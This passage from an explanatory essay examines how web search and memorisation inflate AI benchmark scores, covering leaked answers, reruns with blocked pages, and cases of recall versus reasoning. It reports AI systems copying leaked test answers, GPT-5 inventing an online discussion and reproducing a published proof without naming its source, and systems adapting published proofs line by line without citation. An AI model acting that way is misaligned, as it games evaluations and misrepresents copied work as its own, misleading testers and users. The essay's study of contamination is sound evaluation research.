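On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, but fewer than 1 per cent of questions had a leaked answer, so copying explains very little of the gain. Leaks probably didn't account for all of the gain on MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites reproduce. There were enough of them to do so, but the agent still correctly answered about 85 per cent of the questions without a leaked answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by at most 4 per cent. Leaks can be much more common in other systems, though. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test.

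### Blocked sites and repeated runs

Developers now look for such cases and correct their scores. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The company found 11 questions that the system had answered in an unintended way, blocked the pages responsible and ran the questions again. The system still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. When Anthropic did the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 answers were still right. A system that copies an answer may therefore have been able to find it properly, and only a second run with the page blocked can show this.

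A list of blocked sites can cover only the places where the tester knows the answers appear. Some test designers embed a marker in their data so that developers can recognise it and leave it out of training, but Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed. They recommend using several filters at once, auditing what each agent retrieved, and publishing the logs. Wang and colleagues also recommend sealed test environments and private or newly generated questions. The offline library in the Erdős test is a sealed environment. It lets the tester control the sources, but it can't show how well a system copes with the live web.

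### Answers that a model remembers

Switching off search doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the web. Long before models could search, researchers used the term "contamination" for test answers appearing in training data, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studies its effect on scores. A model that has memorised "ten disks, four pegs, 49" has done no more reasoning than one that reads it on a page.

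*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system has solved a problem or reproduced a known answer. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments and an invented online discussion, it produced an elegant, correct proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without recognising the source. GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when they later asked it the question in a fresh session.

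People who see no important difference between recall and retrieval can point to this case. They argue that if copying from a page earns no credit for reasoning, reciting from memory shouldn't either. A ban on search only changes where the text may be stored, and it draws the boundary that Clark and Chalmers rejected for Otto's notebook. Retrieval is also easier for testers to check, because a search leaves a record of the pages the model opened, while a memorised proof is hard to trace to its source.

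Others, including Hendrycks and his co-authors, who call such workarounds "capability contortions", reply that remembering is an ability in itself. A model can use what it remembers when the connection is down, or when nothing in the question suggests looking anything up. A patient in an emergency has good reason to prefer a doctor who knows the dose to one who has to search for it.

Each side is right about a different ability. Recalling an answer shows that the network has stored it, which is what a test of knowledge should measure, but it is no better evidence of reasoning than finding the answer by search. A test of reasoning must therefore exclude both memorised and retrieved answers. A question about eleven disks does this if the answer for eleven is neither on the page nor in the training data. A system may also combine recall and search, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether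 search agents are merely verifying what they already know.

In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, Tao describes a spectrum between reciting a solution and inventing one. At one end, the model reproduces a complete solution that is already in print. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. Problem 728 was somewhere in between. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports results closer to the copying end. They come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. Several times, a system solved one of these new problems by adapting a published proof line by line, down to the notation, without citing it.

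### What a score with search can support

What a tester can conclude from a high score with search depends on what else they have established:

| What the tester has established | What the score supports |
|---|---|
| The answers were correct | The system returns correct answers to questions like these while the relevant pages are online |
| No page that the system opened contained the answer | The system combined sources, worked the answer out or remembered it |
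| The system also answered altered questions whose answers were neither online nor in its training data | The system can reason from what it finds or knows |
| Nobody had solved the problems when the system attempted them | The system produced new solutions, though perhaps with familiar methods |

None of these results shows what the network would score without search. Assuming that it would do as well repeats the mistake of the people who overrated their own knowledge after searching the web. But the first row is enough for many purposes. A mathematician who wants to know whether somebody has already solved a problem needs a system that finds the paper. If the system produced its own proof instead, the mathematician might spend months working on a result already in print.
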